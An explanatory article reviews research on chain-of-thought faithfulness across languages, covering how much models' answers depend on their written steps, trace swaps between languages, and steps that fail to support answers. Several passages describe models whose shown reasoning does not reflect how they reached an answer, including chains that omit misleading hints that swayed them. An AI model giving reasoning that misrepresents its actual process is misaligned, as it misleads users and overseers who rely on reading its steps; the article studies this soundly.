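In principle, reasoning in vectors instead of text would spare a Telugu speaker the cost of long traces in a script that takes many tokens. It would not help a model that misreads the Telugu question, and the vectors might still carry the English bias that Wendler and colleagues found in the middle layers of Llama 2. The user would also have no reasoning steps to read in any language.

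## Do answers depend on the steps written in other languages?

Answers often depend on the written steps. In small open models, answers to factual questions depend on them more in languages with less training text. Altering one word of the steps changed 4% of these answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The steps also tend to be worse in languages with less training text, so a model can depend more on its steps where they are less reliable.

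### Why a higher score does not settle the question

A model that scores higher when it writes out steps may not be using their content. It may work out the answer internally and then write steps that fit it, or it may benefit only from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

Some evidence supports the first possibility. When Liu and colleagues cut reasoning traces short on MGSM, most of the correct answers gained in the early and middle parts of the trace came before the trace stated the result. Another model in their study, Nemotron-32B, often wrote the right answer within the first fifth of its trace, then kept checking and reconsidering.

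The steps may still have been useful. In the problem about Janet's ducks, a trace that stops after 16 - 3 - 4 = 9 does not include the answer, but it leaves only 9 × 2 to work out.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They cannot observe that process directly, so they usually test one part of faithfulness, the answer's reliance on the written steps. They alter the steps, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same when the steps are nonsense, the model probably did not need them.

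### Altering the steps in eight languages

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, ran this test on 1,347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using the English originals and professional translations into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Of these questions, 771 mainly test knowledge of subjects such as medicine and world religions, and 576 need reasoning, mostly in maths and logic. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Aya families.

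Each model first wrote its steps and an answer in the language of the question. The researchers then altered the steps and measured the probability that the model still gave to its original answer:

Reliance = log P(answer, given the original steps) − log P(answer, given the altered steps)

If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.36, reliance is about 1. If the alteration makes no difference, it is 0.

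They fitted a line to the average reliance in each language against the logarithm of the amount of web text in that language. The table gives the change in reliance for every tenfold increase in text. A negative number means that models rely more on their steps in languages with less text.

| Alteration | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third of the steps | -0.08 | 0.24 |
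| Replace every character with a dot | -0.15 | 0.08 |
| Replace one word with its opposite | -0.16 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase the first three quarters and let the model finish | -0.22 | -0.03 |

On knowledge questions, reliance rose as text became scarcer under every alteration except the first, where the trend was not significant. On reasoning questions, no alteration produced a significant rise.

The clearest evidence comes from introducing a one-word mistake into the steps. On knowledge questions, this lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba cases. When the mistake had an effect, the effect was not significantly larger in Yoruba. Models therefore used their steps for more answers in Yoruba, but did not depend on them significantly more for each answer.

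These percentages count any drop in probability of more than about 1%, and most of these drops do not change the answer. In world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the mistake changed the chosen option in 2% of English cases and about 10% of Yoruba ones.

The number of changed answers differs between the two kinds of question in the same way. Among knowledge questions that a model answered in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40.

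### Recall or reasoning

Resck and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Reliance Hypothesis. A model can ignore a mistake in its steps if it recalls the relevant fact, but when it cannot recall the fact in Yoruba, it has little else to rely on and follows the mistake. Maths problems have to be worked out in any language, which would explain why reliance on the steps for those questions does not depend on the amount of text in the language. The hypothesis also fits the gains from steps on knowledge questions, which were much larger in Latvian and Giriama than in English.

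Resck and colleagues also found that models relied more on the steps in languages where they were less confident of their final answers, with a correlation of -0.97 between the language averages. Within any one language, though, models relied on the steps no more for less confident answers than for confident ones, which complicates this account. Resck and colleagues argue that a shortage of knowledge affecting a whole language would produce this pattern. But their hypothesis concerns whether a model can recall a particular fact, which varies from question to question.

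The confidence measure may be at fault because it was taken after the model had written its steps. By then, a model can be sure of an answer it could not have recalled without them. A better test would first have the model answer without steps, then compare how much it relies on its steps for the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

### How strong is the Yoruba result?

Only 35% of attempts in Yoruba produced both steps and a usable answer, compared with 97% in English. The Yoruba rate was 4% for Aya and 13% for Llama. The attempts that produced both may be unusual, and Resck and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have behaved differently.

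Qwen2.5-7B gave the most usable Yoruba answers, covering 69% of the questions, but its results support the trend least. On knowledge questions, the correlation between its reliance and the amount of text was 0.04, compared with -0.51 for Gemma. When the researchers left out Aya and Llama, the effect of text on reliance for knowledge questions shrank by more than half but remained significant, while the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was no longer significant.

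The inserted mistakes also varied by language. A larger Qwen model wrote them, and it followed the instruction to change a single word in 67% of English cases but only about half of Bengali and Swahili ones. Some of its other edits rewrote or shortened the whole chain. Adjusting for edit size halved the effect on knowledge questions.

Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the range in the amount of training text across the eight languages, so the trend depends heavily on those two. The study also provides little evidence about large models or reasoning models, which may be much more capable in Yoruba.

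### Swapping reasoning traces between languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested reasoning models, mainly the distilled R1 family. They forced each model to reason in the language of the question, then gave it a trace it had written in another language for the same problem and asked for an answer.

The answers largely followed the trace the model was given, even when it was written in another language. On MGSM, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 88% of the Chinese problems with its own Chinese traces and 40% when given its Telugu traces instead. On the Telugu problems, its accuracy rose from 28% to 87% when it received its Chinese traces. With Chinese traces, it therefore did almost as well on Telugu questions as on Chinese ones.

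The language of the question and of the trace still made some difference. With Swahili traces, the same model solved 33% of the problems when the question was in English and 26% when the question was in Swahili. Translating Swahili or Telugu traces into English before giving them to the model usually raised accuracy.

Copying may explain much of this, because a complete trace normally contains the final number, and a model can repeat that number without following the reasoning.

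### Changing the last number

Zhao and colleagues tested how much models copy from each trace by altering one number in its last sentence. In a separate test, they removed the last third of the trace. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 on MGSM. The first two columns give the loss in accuracy as a share of the model's original accuracy, to account for the low starting score in Swahili.

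| Language | Accuracy lost, last third removed | Accuracy lost, last number changed | Answers that repeated the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| German | 35% | 65% | 43% |
| Chinese | 16% | 71% | 59% |
| Thai | 25% | 75% | 61% |
| Swahili | 43% | 73% | 60% |

In English, the model usually ignored the false number and gave the right answer, but in the other four languages it lost most of its accuracy. Model size seems to matter mainly in English. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions, the share of answers that repeated the false number fell from 56% to 12% in English but rose from 53% to 60% in Swahili.

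Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. This holds for the 32-billion-parameter model, but not for every model they tested. The 70-billion-parameter distilled R1, built on Llama, repeated the wrong number in 24% of its English answers but only 7% of its Chinese ones.

Two Qwen3 models behaved differently. They rarely repeated the wrong number in any language, but they lost between 72% and 89% of their accuracy when the last third of the trace was missing. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the test questions were in these models' training data. Memorised answers would explain why a wrong number had little effect, but not why accuracy fell so much without the ending. The models may instead have detected that the last number was inconsistent with the earlier steps.

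These results may be consistent with those of Resck and colleagues, who found no trend on reasoning questions. Zhao and colleagues did not find a steady trend with the amount of training text either. Reliance on the steps was about as high in Chinese and Thai as in Swahili, but lower in English. Zhao and colleagues also used easier problems than much of the maths in the study by Resck and colleagues. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong model can solve some school problems in English without writing out steps, and it may use that ability to overrule a false number. On harder maths, it would need the steps in English too.

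### Steps that do not support the answer

A model may rely on its steps even when they are poor, so researchers also need to check the quality of the steps. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked whether a reader who saw only the steps would reach the same conclusion as the model. They collected about 65,000 responses from six Llama and Qwen models to Global-MMLU questions on subjects such as history and politics.

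They translated each response into English, removed the final answer and asked another model, Llama 4 Scout, which option the remaining steps supported. If that option differed from the original answer, they counted a mismatch. The table shows mismatches as a percentage of responses, averaged over the six models.

| Language | All responses | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
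| English | 2.4 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Spanish | 3.1 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| Ukrainian | 3.6 | 1.3 | 13.9 |
| Arabic | 4.9 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| Hindi | 6.2 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Korean | 10.9 | 7.9 | 22.5 |

Ovalle and colleagues report that mismatches were at least twice as common in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones. The average rates were 6.2% and 2.7%, though the ratio was slightly below two for one of the six models.

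Script is probably not the main cause. Ukrainian, which is written in Cyrillic, had a mismatch rate close to that of Spanish, and without Korean the average for non-Latin scripts falls to 4.9%. Among correct answers, the rate was below 2% in every language except Korean. Much of the remaining difference comes from wrong answers, which had more mismatches and were more common in Hindi and Arabic.

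One Korean response illustrates a mismatch between steps and answer. The question asked what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. The model wrote that the share was probably over 40%, that it needed more data, and that it could choose 40% or 55%. Those steps do not justify either option. Across all languages, vague facts and unsupported claims were the most common faults, ahead of errors in logic.

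The automatic check by Llama 4 Scout is fairly rough. Scout agreed with human annotators on 62.5% of 24 test cases. In one published example, the steps in a Ukrainian response reject option A and argue for D, which the model chose. Scout described the argument for D but gave the letter A, so it wrongly reported a mismatch. The researchers also checked translation quality only in Spanish, on 30 examples, so some of the Korean mismatches could come from translation.

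### Relying more on worse steps

The findings of higher reliance and more mismatches can both be true. The two studies covered different cases, since Korean, Hindi and Arabic all have far more text than Swahili or Yoruba, and mismatches were a minority everywhere. A mismatch suggests that the model did not follow its steps, but it does not prove that the steps had no influence. The Korean response about population narrowed the choice to two figures, and changing those figures might well have changed the answer.

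How much a model relies on its reasoning steps is separate from how good those steps are. In the experiment by Resck and colleagues, usable answers in Yoruba were right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, yet a one-word mistake affected these answers most often. In the trace swaps, a model given its own poor Telugu traces also followed them to wrong answers on problems it could solve in Chinese.

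Resck and colleagues suggest that reading a model's steps may be most informative in low-resource languages, because the answers depend on them more. They are right in that a wrong answer is more likely to result from an error in the steps, but this dependence does not make the answer more likely to be correct.

### The same answer with different steps

The reasoning a model shows in English is usually different from the reasoning it shows users in other languages. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the steps of six newer and mostly larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, in seven languages. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in both languages being compared.

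They matched the steps in the two languages and scored their similarity on a scale where unrelated sentences score 0 and a sentence and its translation score 1. The average was between 0.50 and 0.63, depending on the model and test. The order of the steps agreed even less. English responses to two wordings of the same question were more alike than responses in two languages, so ordinary variation between responses does not explain all of the difference.

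Comparing whole responses can hide differences between their steps. Among the quarter of response pairs that were most similar overall, between 52% and 67% were not in the quarter with the most similar steps. If overall similarity were unrelated to step similarity, the figure would be 75%.

Many problems have several valid solutions, so different steps are not necessarily worse, and Sun and colleagues do not treat a low score as a failure. But when the steps differ, a teacher's approval of the English explanation does not cover the one a Hindi-speaking pupil will read.

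### Checking an answer by reading its steps

A mismatch between the steps and the answer is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. Based on figures from Ovalle and colleagues, about 73% of Qwen2.5-72B's Hindi answers that didn't match their steps were wrong, compared with 22% of all its Hindi answers. In English, the shares were 42% and 11%.

Answers that match their steps can still be wrong, as about 17% were in Hindi and 10% in English. Most wrong answers come with steps that appear to support them, so a reader has to check both that the steps are true and that they lead to the answer.

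To check the answer to a maths problem, the reader can first compare the model's restatement of the problem with the original, because misreading causes many of the errors in low-resource languages, and then redo the arithmetic. The last line needs particular care because some models repeat a wrong final number even when the earlier steps are correct. For a factual question, the reader needs an outside source for the main claims, because a confident explanation in Yoruba may not draw on anything the model learned in training.

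Judging the steps by their style is unreliable. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) measured 16 features of maths traces in ten languages, including length, self-checking and similarity to English reasoning. The number of steps had almost no relation to correctness. Most of the other features were associated with correct answers on average, but the strength of the association varied widely between languages, and its direction was sometimes reversed. Readers used to English traces may therefore misjudge traces in other languages.

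Resck and colleagues cite a multilingual study in which researchers put misleading hints in the prompt, and almost none of the written chains mentioned the hints. An answer can therefore depend on every written step and also on something the steps omit, which even careful reading would not reveal.
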